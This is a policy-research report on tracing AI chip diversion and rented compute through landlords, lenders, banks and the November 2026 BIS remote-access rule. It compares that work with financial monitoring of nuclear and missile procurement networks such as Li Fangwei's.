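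The best public clue about capacity comes from a landlord's letter to its lenders. The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed’s unit* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Bridge Data Centres, a landlord in Malaysia, told its lenders in February 2026 that it had given another cloud company 68.4 megawatts previously earmarked for Megaspeed. That capacity could have run about 45,600 chips, or $1.7 billion worth of servers.

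The change does not prove that any chips were missing. Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its block list in 2025, so Megaspeed may have given up space because it could no longer fill it. An investigator would need a dated list of Megaspeed's other leases to tell whether chips were missing.

Indonesian police raided a Megaspeed subsidiary in 2026 and found rows of empty server racks without GPUs, according to a Straits Times report cited by NDTV. Singapore's authorities suspect that servers declared for Malaysia went elsewhere. Malaysia lets companies import AI chips without a permit but has required one for re-exports since July 2025, so Malaysian customs officers are checking whether chips have left the country. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has said there is no evidence that they did, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

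#### Who paid for the hardware

Speedmatrix had assets of about $2.14 billion at the end of 2024, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). That is a remarkable sum for a subsidiary of a company then less than two years old, and the next step is to find out who supplied the money.

The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S’pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (2026) found in a public register that Speedmatrix had pledged computer equipment and other assets to Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that Alibaba owns. The agreement dates from June 2024, and the register still listed it as active in November 2026. Creditors register such pledges to protect their claims if the borrower fails, and registration makes their names public.

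Reuters reviewed 110 internal Megaspeed contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth $13.3 billion in total, according to Mint's *Nvidia Blackwell’s $3.6 billion deals*. Business Today's *Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip deals with Alibaba unit, others* notes that the total includes customer deposits, data-centre agreements and loans as well as equipment orders. Dividing it by the price of a chip would therefore greatly overstate how many chips Megaspeed bought.

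Two of the entries involving Apex are more useful. One records a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems, and the other records a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems. Both come to about $3.45 million per system. If that is close to the price of the hardware, the deposit covered the full cost of the machines before Apex had used them. Indosat paid about $3.1 million for each 72-chip rack, so these systems may be similar racks. If they are, and the entries do not overlap, they represent about 76,000 chips and 114 megawatts.

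This explains the financing but raises questions about Megaspeed's customer. Washington allowed Chinese companies to rent chips abroad for years, as Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links* reports, so Apex could have had a lawful reason to pay in advance. The records do not identify the final users or show that any hardware went to China.

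One smaller payment was late, although Megaspeed appeared to be rich. In August 2026 the seller of a site for a Megaspeed data centre in Johor issued a default notice over 225.9 million ringgit, about $55 million. The buyer, another Megaspeed subsidiary, paid within two weeks, and the seller did not say where the money came from. The payment may have been late only because cash was short after Nvidia stopped supplying the company. The late payment also shows that this site could not have housed the servers imported in 2025.

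#### Ownership and the company's response

Megaspeed began in 2023 as a Singapore offshoot of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. NDTV reports that Alice Huang, who later ran it, acquired the unit that year and renamed it. Its current owner is Swiftdata, a little-known Singapore company whose only director also runs Megaspeed. Reporters who visited Swiftdata's registered address found an interior-design firm whose co-founder denied knowing Swiftdata, according to The Business Times' *英伟达芯片审查风波中，阿里巴巴与Megaspeed的融资联系经由新马子公司被追踪* (2026).

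These changes matter because server makers have to show Nvidia that a large customer has three years of corporate records and no Chinese majority owner. Comparing the registered owner's resources with the size of the purchases can show whether most of the money comes from someone else.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said that several inspections and reviews by BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of illegal transfers. The ministry said in November 2026 that Speedmatrix "has never been cleared". Megaspeed has since hired an American law firm to count its GPUs but has not disclosed how many it owns or which models. A count would be more convincing if the law firm compared serial numbers with sales records and confirmed that the servers were running.

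On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, Speedmatrix, Apex and four other companies on the Entity List, and it will normally refuse them licences. The listing reflects a judgement about risk and is not a conviction. Alibaba calls Apex's inclusion "erroneous" and says Apex has never diverted restricted chips.

### Aperia

Prosecutors in Singapore have charged five people and six companies in connection with Aperia, a cloud company and former official Nvidia partner. They allege that Aperia obtained servers from Dell, Supermicro and Asus by making false statements, including a claim to Dell that it would be the end user, according to The Standard's *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud* and Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore* (2026). Two other companies then allegedly acquired 917 of the servers in 41 transactions between May 2024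 and February 2025.

The 917 servers were worth more than $100 million, or about $109,000 each if the total was not much higher. A server with eight H100s costs almost three times as much, so many of the servers may have contained fewer or cheaper chips. Singapore's authorities say only that the equipment may have included Nvidia chips. Converting the number of servers into megawatts without knowing the model would be misleading.

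The payments could still have contradicted Aperia's claim to be the end user. Cloud customers normally pay rent over months or years, whereas a buyer of 22 servers pays a few million dollars at once. A bank that knew Aperia's stated business could have asked why it was receiving such payments. The answer could be innocent, because some cloud companies sell their servers to a finance company and lease them back. In that case the servers would still be in the data centre.

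The main charges concern deception of suppliers and criminal proceeds, not breaches of American export controls. Aperia denies wrongdoing, and its chief executive, Alan Wei Zhaolun, pleaded not guilty (Hess, 2026, *Exec pleads no guilty in Singapore over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips*). Separately, according to Business Today, Bloomberg traced 22 Dell servers with restricted H800 chips from Aperia to a data-centre company in Shanghai and verified their serial numbers with a source familiar with the sale. How the servers got there remains unclear. Dell says it stopped selling to Aperia in February 2025 because of concerns about diversion.

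Comparing whole countries can also be misleading. Singapore accounted for 18% of Nvidia's revenue in one financial year, but its government said that only about 1% of Nvidia's chips physically went there. Companies often use a Singapore office to pay for servers in other countries, so the check has to use the delivery address rather than the billing address.

### Aivres and RiCloud AI

Two Chinese-owned companies in California complicate the check because they can buy chips as American customers. One of them, Aivres, was called Inspur, like its Chinese parent, but changed its name after the US government blacklisted companies in the Inspur group in March 2023. Aivres itself is not on the blacklist, according to Outlook India's *How Nvidia Chips Reach Firms With Chinese Ownership Despite US Curbs*, which relays a CBS News investigation.

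According to trade records, Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion worth of technology to South-East Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. About $3 billion of this was computers with Blackwell chips for two companies in Malaysia, Megaspeed and Aolani. At $43,500 per chip, those computers alone would contain about 69,000 chips and need roughly 100 megawatts. A capacity check would have to cover Megaspeed and Aolani, since Aivres sells servers and does not need to run them.

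Aivres also supplied Indosat's 32 racks, which Indosat bought to serve INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up. Export-control lawyers told the Wall Street Journal that the arrangement complied with the rules. PC Gamer reported that the servers were going to China, while Indosat's chief executive describes the deal as serving a foreign customer. If the racks are in Indonesia, their data centre should be drawing about 3.5 megawatts to run them. Checking for that power draw would establish where the racks are, but not whether their use is lawful.

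RiCloud AI, a data-centre company whose parent is based in Shenzhen, became an Nvidia partner in December 2025, about ten weeks after its founding. In 2026 it agreed to lease 300 B300 servers for $120 million to Agencia Comercial Spirits, a Taiwanese company better known for importing whisky. The servers' 2,400 chips would need only 3.6 megawatts, which many commercial data centres could supply. Checking the customer's finances would be a better test, because a whisky importer would need an unusual source of money to pay $120 million. The American government has not accused RiCloud or its parent of wrongdoing.

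### What lenders know

Bridge Data Centres had to tell its lenders about a change of tenant that the public learned of only two months later. Lenders routinely get this kind of information, because they depend on a project's income or equipment for repayment. What they learn depends on what they finance:

| Loan | What the lender usually asks for | What it reveals about chips |
|---|---|---|
| For a data-centre building | Tenants, leases, construction budget, power contracts and engineers' site reports | How much capacity each tenant has reserved |
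| For servers | Invoices, equipment lists with serial numbers, locations, insurance and customer contracts | How many chips the borrower has and where they should be |

Unlike a bank that only transfers a payment, a lender can demand documents before it releases the money and regular reports until the borrower repays it. If the servers secure the loan, the lender has a strong reason to check that the borrower has them, since it can't sell equipment that has gone to China. It may also have the right to send an inspector.

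But lenders look for credit risk, not smuggling. A landlord's lender may be satisfied as long as the tenant pays rent, even if the racks are empty. A lender that relies on a rich parent company's guarantee may not inspect the servers at all. A lender connected to the customer, as Apex was, may not want to expose the arrangement. A buyer that pays from its own funds has no lender to check its purchases. Replicas that can fool a manufacturer's auditor can probably also fool a bank's.

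### Who could combine the records

No single organisation normally holds all the records needed for the check.

| Record | Holder | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Sales by model and serial number | Chip and server makers | The number of chips delivered |
| Imports and re-exports | Customs | Whether the chips entered or officially left |
| Leases and metered power | Data-centre landlords | The buyer's capacity and how much it uses |
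| Loan files | Lenders | The source of finance and the equipment's stated location |
| Pledges and ownership | Company registers | The names of owners and secured creditors |
| Payments | Banks | Who actually paid |

Landlords' records are particularly important when the buyer is a tenant. The electricity company may bill the landlord for the whole site, so only the landlord would know, for example, that a tenant with 20 megawatts reserved is using only one megawatt.

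A government could request most of these records once it had opened an investigation. Malaysia comes closest to doing so. Its trade ministry leads an inquiry with the police, customs, the tax authority, the communications regulator and the central bank, which houses the country's financial intelligence unit. The police began investigating in April 2025, and the ministry passes findings to the United States. The named agencies do not include an energy regulator, so the inquiry may have to obtain power data separately.

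American investigators have used part of the same method. They opened an inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to the company a month later. The United States added Megaspeed to the Entity List only in November 2026, so even a large, visible buyer can operate for a long time between the first suspicion and a public restriction.

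Journalists and researchers do much of the public investigation. They bought trade data and searched company registers to trace Megaspeed's imports and its link with Apex. According to Republic World's *Nvidia's Chips Reaching China?*, C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates smuggling, combines corporate filings with satellite images, and it examined ownership records for CBS News. But these investigators cannot see leases or power readings unless somebody leaks them.

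All these inquiries began with suspicion of a particular company. A routine check could instead require the buyer to name a data centre before a large delivery, and the landlord to confirm how many megawatts the buyer has reserved there. For a $500 million order, the seller would ask for evidence of about 20 megawatts. The check would have forced OBON to name a site before it received its first few thousand servers, but it would not stop a buyer with an accomplice at the data centre.

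## Can payments for rented computing reveal who is using it?

A company that rents computing power from a data centre receives no servers, so there is no shipment to trace to it. The data centre's owner may have bought the chips lawfully, and an inspector can confirm that every chip is in place without learning who is using them over the internet.

American export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips, which gave them a strong reason to rent. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became leading importers of the chips, and data centres there sold computing time to customers in China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). This appeared to be legal. BIS had advised that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity as a service, because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government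 Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Until November 2026, a bank that recognised a Chinese company's payment for rented chips would usually have had no offence to report.

### What the bill leaves out

Large cloud providers sell storage, databases and ordinary processors as well as AI chips, and often charge for everything on one invoice. The bank sees the total and perhaps an account number. A $1.4 million payment could cover a month of training AI or running a busy shopping website.

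Even if a bank knows that the whole bill is for H100s, it can't work out how many the customer used. At $2.50 an hour, $1.4 million buys 560,000 chip-hours. That is enough to run 760 chips for a month, 7,600 chips for three days, or 76 chips for ten months.

A reseller makes the payment even harder to interpret. Suppose a developer in Shanghai wants to rent 1,000 H100s in a Malaysian data centre. It pays a reseller in Singapore $2 million a month, and the reseller pays the data centre $1.8 million. The data centre and its bank both have the Singapore company on file as the customer. Only the reseller's bank handles both payments, and it might notice that most of the money from Shanghai goes to Malaysia within days.

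Honest resellers produce the same pattern, because they earn a small margin by passing on capacity. If a reseller has thirty customers and pays the data centre one combined sum, even its own bank can't tell whose money paid for which chips. An investigator would need the reseller's usage records.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS released the interim final rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on 16 November, and it took effect three days later, while BIS was still collecting comments. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to an overseas data centre if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or any other country under an American arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran. The threshold is 12 million TPP, either in one data centre or across several linked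 ones that work as a single pool (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of these countries. For example, it treats Apex, the Singapore company that Alibaba owns, as Chinese. Apex's payments to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary would have gone from Singapore to Malaysia, and neither country is under an embargo.

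A customer with no Chinese owner can also bring a data centre under the rule. According to Holland & Knight, this happens when the customer trains AI models for a company in one of the listed countries, helps to train them, or supplies models to it. Payments may give little sign of this. If a Singapore laboratory trains a model on rented chips and licenses it to a company in Beijing, the money from Beijing will look like an ordinary software fee.

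Before shipping, suppliers must obtain information about the data centre's own know-your-customer checks, including whether anyone in a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls its customers, and be able to produce it for BIS. If the data centre can't or won't provide the information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, which makes it riskier for suppliers to avoid asking questions. Katten adds that a supplier can still go ahead if it resolves the red flag first.

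The obligations continue after delivery. If a data centre receives chips and a year later starts serving a listed company above the threshold, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this applies even if the current holder of the chips had no part in the original sale.

A separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil depends on where the chips go, regardless of who rents them. Katten notes that exporters must file monthly reports on shipments to the exempt American-headquartered companies. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for deals that involve only preapproved companies.

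### Ninety days for existing customers

A data centre that already served a listed company above the threshold has until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. If it continues without one, it may "face future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that the rule leaves open important questions about which existing arrangements qualify.

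Indosat's 32 server racks in Indonesia may be among them. If their 2,300 Blackwell chips perform like B200s, they total about 83 million TPP, almost seven times the threshold. If INF Tech, Indosat's customer in Shanghai, was already using all the chips when the rule took effect, Indosat would need a licence to continue.

The deadline could help both BIS and banks. BIS learns from each licence application about an arrangement it might otherwise have had to discover itself. After the deadline, a bank that sees a Chinese-owned company still making large monthly payments to a Malaysian data centre can ask whether the data centre has a licence.

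A large payment for rented computing may have an innocent explanation. The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or content to users, if the supplier reports the customer, the TPP and its own checks to BIS. An online retailer could rent 5,000 chips for this purpose and pay the same as an AI developer. The exemption is unclear, because Katten found a passage in the rule's introduction that would require even these data centres to obtain a licence after 90 days.

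### Who wrote it

BIS's own announcement describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) and WilmerHale both quote the phrase, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer report a similar statement in the rule's introduction. WilmerHale interprets the wording as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

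The Treasury's role matters for financial monitoring because the department could also use FinCEN to tell banks how to recognise a violation. So far the duties fall on companies that supply the hardware or hold it after export. Banks have no new duty to look for rented chips, although there is now a new offence for them to suspect.

### The threshold in chips and dollars

An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 990 by 16 gives 15,840 TPP, so 12 million TPP is about 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate of about 750 from the news site TechCrunch. A B200 has about 36,000 TPP, so about 330 of them reach the same total.

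| | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips at the threshold | about 760 | about 330 |
| Rent for a month | $1.4 million at $2.50 an hour | $1.3 million to $1.4 million at $5.50 to $5.80 an hour |
| Price of the servers | $28 million at $37,500 per chip | $14 million at $43,500 per chip |
| Power | 0.8 megawatts | 0.5 megawatts |

The monthly rent is nearly the same for both chips, so a bank could use a single figure of about $1.4 million as a rough guide. At the October transaction price of $2.74 an hour, the monthly rent for H100s rises to $1.5 million.

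However, the amount a customer pays in rent is a poor substitute for the legal test. The threshold is based on how much computing power a customer can use at once, while the bill also depends on how long the customer uses it. For about $1.4 million, a customer could rent 7,600 H100s for three days, which is ten times the threshold, or 76 H100s for ten months, which is a tenth of it.

The threshold is low compared with the largest training runs but high compared with the strictest treaty proposal. At 40% of peak speed, 760 H100s complete about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days and almost 10^25 in a year, so a run of 10^26 FLOP would take them about ten years. The 90-day run would be more than twice the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, so a Chinese company could stay within the American rule while carrying out a run that the treaty would forbid. Renting sixteen H100s, the treaty's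 threshold for monitoring, costs about $29,000 a month.

### Could a bank notice the bill?

The data centre's bank probably couldn't tell from payments who is using the rented computing. A customer at the threshold would have accounted for less than 1% of Nebius's AI-cloud revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

The customer's bank has a better chance, because it can compare the bill with the customer's business. An established games company might spend $1.4 million a month on cloud services. A consultancy with three employees that suddenly starts spending the same amount would look strange, especially if a company in China sends it slightly more than that each month. But the actual user's main account may be with a Chinese bank, which has no reason to report a breach of American export rules to FinCEN.

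Very large arrangements are easier to find. If the 615 systems in Apex's recorded $2.12 billion deal with Megaspeed were racks of 72 chips similar to the B200, they totaled about 130 times the threshold. A bank would be unlikely to overlook a $2 billion payment, and checking who owns Apex would lead it to Alibaba.

A renter can also divide its work among unconnected data centres and stay below 12 million TPP at each. Training one model across separate sites is slower and harder, but running finished models or training several small ones requires little communication between sites. If the renter pays from a single account, its bank may be the only company that sees the full amount. If a different affiliate rents each share, several banks will each see only part of the total.

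### What providers know and banks do not

The company that operates the chips can answer many of the questions a payment leaves open. A bank can answer others, mainly about the customer's money and owners.

| Question | Cloud provider | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Which chips did the customer use, and how many? | Knows from its own systems | Rarely knows |
| How long did the customer use them? | Has hourly records | Sees only the total charge |
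| Was the customer training a model? | Can often tell from the pattern of use | Can't tell |
| Who owns the customer? | Often knows only what the customer declares | Has to check its own customers' owners |
| Where did the money come from? | Sees who paid the bill | Can see who paid the customer |
| Does the customer rent elsewhere? | Usually doesn't know | Can see payments to other providers |

The last three answers in the bank column apply only to the customer's own bank. The provider's bank would know little more about the customer than the provider does.

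A provider can often recognise training without looking at the customer's data. In a large training run, hundreds of chips work close to full speed for weeks and constantly exchange data. A finished model that answers users' questions works in many shorter bursts, which tend to vary with the time of day. The provider may not know what the model is for, because the customer can encrypt its files and the contract may forbid the provider from reading them. If the direct customer is a reseller, the provider may also not know who started the run.

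Providers can also act faster than banks. A bank can close an account, but the customer may already have paid for six months of computing. The provider can cut off access the same day, and the chips remain in its building.

An investigator would learn most by combining the cloud provider's records with the bank's. Suppose a provider reports that a small Singapore company has used 2,000 H100s continuously for two months. The company's bank records could show that its only income came from a developer in Shanghai. Neither record would be conclusive alone, since small companies can have rich investors and Singapore firms have many lawful customers in China. A cloud provider can't join the scheme under which American financial institutions share such information, so a government agency would have to obtain both records and compare them.

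### Know-your-customer checks for computing power

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim borrowed an idea from banking in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of customers who use enough computing power to develop the most advanced models, keep records on them and report high-risk ones to the American government. The computing threshold would change as technology improved, and most customers would stay below it.

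Egan and Heim argued that controlling cloud access is more precise than controlling chip sales. A government can't easily take back a chip after export, but a provider can limit how much computing power a customer uses or suspend its access at any time. They also wanted other countries to adopt similar schemes, because customers could otherwise move to providers that checked them less carefully.

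In January 2024 BIS proposed a rule that would have put part of this idea into practice. American cloud providers would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers and make sure that their foreign resellers did the same. The information they collected would have included each customer's means and source of payment. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

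The proposal relied on two presidential orders, one from 2021 on cyberattacks and one from 2023 on AI. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, which removed the main basis for the reports on AI training. BIS does not appear to have finalized the rule.

| | Egan and Heim, 2023 | Proposed rule, January 2024 | Rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Cloud providers | American cloud providers and their foreign resellers | Chip suppliers and overseas data centres |
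| Which users | Anyone above a threshold for advanced AI | All foreign customers | Companies with headquarters or a parent in a listed country, above 12 million TPP |
| What the government receives | Reports on high-risk customers | Reports on foreign customers training certain large models | Licence applications, and suppliers' records if it asks |
| Status | Proposal | Apparently never completed | In force |

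The 2026 rule covers data centres that the 2024 proposal would have missed, because it applies to American-controlled chips even in a data centre with no American owner. It also gives providers a commercial reason to cooperate, since a data centre that refuses to describe its customer checks may be unable to buy more chips.

But the new rule does not require regular reports to the government about who is using computing power. It also applies to exports, so it would not normally cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. The 2024 proposal would have required the provider there to identify its customer. Egan and Heim's scheme is the closest of the three to a model for a treaty that limits AI training everywhere, because it would cover any large user, not only those with links to particular countries.

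### The industry's objections

Lawyers for the industry question whether BIS has the power to regulate rentals. BIS's earlier advice treated computing capacity as a service outside the export rules. WilmerHale argues that BIS's support for the proposed Remote Access Security Act also suggests the agency thought it needed a change in the law. The House of Representatives passed the bill overwhelmingly in mid-January 2026 (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it had not become law when BIS issued the rule.

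BIS calls the rule a "logical extension of existing controls". The agency already required a licence to supply these chips to Chinese-headquartered companies abroad, and the new requirement still concerns the supply or transfer of chips. That argument is stronger for new shipments than for chips that were already in a data centre and stay there. A court would be most likely to scrutinise the claim that a change of customer is a "transfer" of the hardware.

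BIS also claims that some rentals were illegal before the new rule. Since October 2023 its regulations have restricted exports "for an entity" with headquarters in China. BIS now says that this restriction always covered data centres where such a company bought the chips or used more than half of the computing power. It encourages companies to disclose past violations. National Law Review objects that the 2023 rule did not expressly mention remote computing, and that the government appeared to allow it. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements "contestable". If BIS is right, investigators could use payments from 2024 and 2025 as evidence of past offences, but otherwise many of those payments would show only lawful trade.

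American cloud companies raised a different objection to the 2024 proposal, warning that foreign customers would move to competitors abroad that did not have to collect their personal details. The 2026 rule partly avoids this problem because it applies to overseas data centres whoever owns them. Its threshold also exempts small customers, whereas the earlier proposal would have required identity checks on every foreign account.

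The most practical objection is that a data centre often can't see its customers' customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warn that existing contracts may not entitle operators to the information they now need. This is a serious problem for a data centre that has a three-year contract with a reseller that refuses to name its clients. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) confirms that the rule covers access through intermediaries, so the data centre can't rely on the reseller's address.

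Operators can fix this in new contracts. Katten recommends that they ban use and resale by companies from the listed countries, require customers to declare whether they train models, and reserve the right to audit, suspend or terminate the service. It also advises adding up the computing power that related customers use across linked sites. A reseller could still give false answers. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), suppliers can be liable if they ignore signs of this, because the rule uses the export regulations' usual broad definition of "knowledge". An audit clause would let the data centre compare the reseller's client list with its usage records and incoming payments. If a client that supposedly rents 50 chips pays for 1,000, the data centre would have good reason to suspend the service.

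## How well has tracking payments worked against weapons programmes?

Governments have tracked payments for nuclear and missile parts for about twenty years, much longer than they have tracked payments for AI chips. In both cases, buyers hide behind front companies and many of the goods have lawful uses. Bank records have helped investigators map procurement networks they already suspected. There is much less evidence that banks find such networks on their own, and the best-documented network apparently kept trading for years after it was exposed.

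### What the international standards require

Proliferation financing means raising or moving money for the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons or the means to deliver them, such as missiles. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets the international standards against money laundering, has no official definition of the term. The working definition in FATF's *Complex Proliferation Financing and Sanctions Evasion Schemes* (2025) includes paying for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, if the buyer wants them for such weapons.

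FATF's binding requirements are narrower. Recommendation 7 requires countries to freeze the assets of people and companies that the UN Security Council has listed for proliferation, and to prevent anyone from giving them money. Since 2020 countries and banks have also had to assess the risk that someone will breach or evade those sanctions. In June 2025 these duties covered only the sanctions on North Korea, because the equivalent UN sanctions over Iran's nuclear programme had lapsed in October 2023.

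The broad definition would cover an AI chip that a missile programme bought to design warheads, but not one smuggled to China to train a chatbot, or even a military model unconnected with these weapons. The binding standard would apply only if the buyer were a listed party or acting for one. The chip-smuggling prosecutions described earlier would therefore fall outside FATF's rules on proliferation unless the chips turned out to be for a weapons programme. FATF's report recommends adopting an official definition within five years, which gives governments a chance to propose a wider one.

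Even the narrow rules work poorly in most countries. By April 2025, FATF and its regional partners had assessed 194 countries, and 105 of them had laws that fully or largely complied with Recommendation 7. Only 25 of those 105 applied the sanctions effectively. Across all 194 countries, 45% of FATF's 38 members and 10% of the other 156 applied the sanctions effectively. These ratings measure how well a country enforces a list of names, which is easier than noticing an unlisted company that buys missile parts. If an AI agreement relied on banks everywhere, many countries would probably pass the necessary laws years before they could enforce them.

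### The Khan network

A. Q. Khan, a leading figure in Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme, secretly sold sensitive goods and technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea from the mid-1980s until 2004. According to *Countering Proliferation Finance* (2016), a report by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, many governments first took notice of proliferation finance after networks like his came to light. In 2004 the Security Council adopted resolution 1540, which requires states to stop private parties from taking part in proliferation, including by funding it, as the guide *What you should know* explains.

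Khan's two decades of sales are therefore weak evidence against financial monitoring, because banks had little reason to look for his payments at the time. The years since are a fairer test. When FATF surveyed governments for a 2008 report, most thought their export controls were adequate, but none had reported a conviction for proliferation financing, according to ASIS International's *Banking Against Proliferation* (2008). In 2025 FATF still described examples of effective investigations and prosecutions as "scarce".

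### Li Fangwei's payments through New York

Li Fangwei, also known as Karl Lee, managed LIMMT, a metals company in the Chinese port of Dalian. Prosecutors in New York charged him in 2009 and 2014, but he has never stood trial there. According to the Manhattan district attorney's announcement, reproduced in Iran Watch's *Indictment of a Chinese Citizen and his Company for Violation of Sanctions* (2009), LIMMT sold ordinary metal products to commercial customers worldwide and high-strength metals to companies belonging to the Iranian military.

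The military goods allegedly included 15,000 kilograms of an aluminium alloy used almost exclusively in long-range missiles and 24,500 kilograms of maraging steel. *Chinese Exports to Iran*, from the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, notes that maraging steel is one of the few materials strong enough for the centrifuges that enrich uranium.

The American government imposed sanctions on LIMMT in 2004 and 2005, and in June 2006 the Treasury barred it from the American financial system. LIMMT then traded under other names, such as Blue Sky Industry Corporation and Wealthy Ocean Enterprises. Between November 2006 and September 2008 it allegedly sent and received dozens of payments through banks in Manhattan. The banks' software would have blocked a transfer in LIMMT's own name, but it let through payments made under the aliases.

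Most of this money did not pay for weapons parts. According to the district attorney's explanation, reproduced by Iran Watch, Iranian military customers paid mainly in euros, while LIMMT's ordinary customers paid mainly in dollars. The New York banks therefore saw payments to a metals exporter for metals. Those payments were illegal only because LIMMT was under sanctions, so even a bank that knew what each customer had bought would have found nothing wrong with most of the goods.

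Addresses were a better clue. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, many of Li's front companies used the same address as LIMMT or a close variant. A bank that compared addresses as well as names could have caught some of them, if the payment message gave the address accurately.

Banks themselves are sometimes responsible for inaccurate payment messages. From 1995 to 2007, the British bank Lloyds TSB falsified information on transfers involving Iran and other sanctioned countries so that American banks would not notice them (Jacobson 2009, *Throwing the Book at Tehran*). Lloyds paid $350 million to settle the case. Prosecutors did not accuse Lloyds of helping Li, but the case shows why a correspondent bank cannot always rely on what another bank tells it.

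The district attorney did not explain who first connected the aliases with LIMMT. He thanked the Treasury, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, two non-profit research groups and the compliance departments of six banks. The banks clearly helped, but by then LIMMT had been on the government's list for almost three years.

#### What the financial evidence achieved

The bank records were central to the 2009 case, because 117 of the 118 counts accused Li and LIMMT of falsifying business records. On the day of the indictment, the Treasury added Li and eight of LIMMT's aliases to its sanctions list, so banks could block those names too.

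By April 2014 federal prosecutors had identified more than 165 dollar transactions since 2006, worth about $8.5 million in total. They also seized $6.895 million, although Li's companies kept their money in China, where American courts could not reach it. The seizure worked as follows:

1. Investigators traced the front companies' money to accounts at Chinese banks.
2. Those banks held dollars of their own in correspondent accounts in the United States.
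3. American law allows prosecutors to seize an equivalent sum from a foreign bank's correspondent account if there is probable cause to believe that money subject to forfeiture is on deposit with that bank abroad.

The U.S. Department of Justice did not accuse any of the banks of wrongdoing. The sum seized equalled about 80% of the value of the transactions prosecutors identified, an unusually good result for money held abroad. Prosecutors could use the same method against a chip buyer whose bank has an American correspondent account, even after the servers have gone.

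The Treasury listed eight more front companies, and the Commerce Department added nine of Li's Chinese suppliers to the Entity List. But Liu (2018), in *Karl Lee, where is he now?*, used Chinese court records, company registers and trade data to show that Li, his family and his associates were still exporting dual-use goods to Iran and neighbouring countries.

In 2023 prosecutors charged Xiangjiang Qiao, an associate of Li, with supplying Iran with a type of graphite used in rocket nozzles. The alleged scheme ran from 2019 to 2022 through a company that had been under American sanctions since 2014. *Karl Lee's Network Lives On* (Krzyzaniak, 2023) describes two transfers through the American financial system, one in 2020 and one in 2021, each for only several thousand dollars. Both went to a Chinese company that public sources had not previously linked to the network. The paper also discusses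 unconfirmed reports that China arrested Li in 2019. If they are correct, the network kept operating after its founder's arrest, as well as under sanctions.

### FinCEN's analysis of Iranian shadow banking

Li's case involved one supplier and a few million dollars. FinCEN's *Iranian Shadow Banking* (2025) tries to describe a whole country's hidden payments, which is closer to what a government would need for AI chips. FinCEN uses "shadow banking" to mean the network of front companies, banks and money exchangers through which Iran avoids sanctions.

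FinCEN's analysts began with suspicious activity reports filed between February 2024 and July 2025. They added reports from American institutions about transfers that certain foreign institutions had sent through correspondent accounts. They kept only 2024 transactions worth at least $500,000, then removed any whose link with Iran they could not confirm through bank data and open sources. This left 2,027 transactions worth about $9 billion, an average of $4.4 million each.

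| Type of company | Money sent or received | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Likely shell companies | $5 billion | 56% |
| Oil companies linked to Iran | $4 billion | 44% |
| Shipping companies | $707 million | 8% |
| Investment companies | $665 million | 7% |
| Possible technology buyers | $413 million | 5% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one payment can involve two types of company. Only 166 companies accounted for 95% of the activity.

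The money generally came from Iranian oil sales. Shell companies in Hong Kong, mostly using accounts in mainland China, then sent billions of dollars to other shell companies in Dubai. Some of the Hong Kong companies also paid firms that appeared to be buying controlled technology for Iran. These payments are the most relevant to AI chips.

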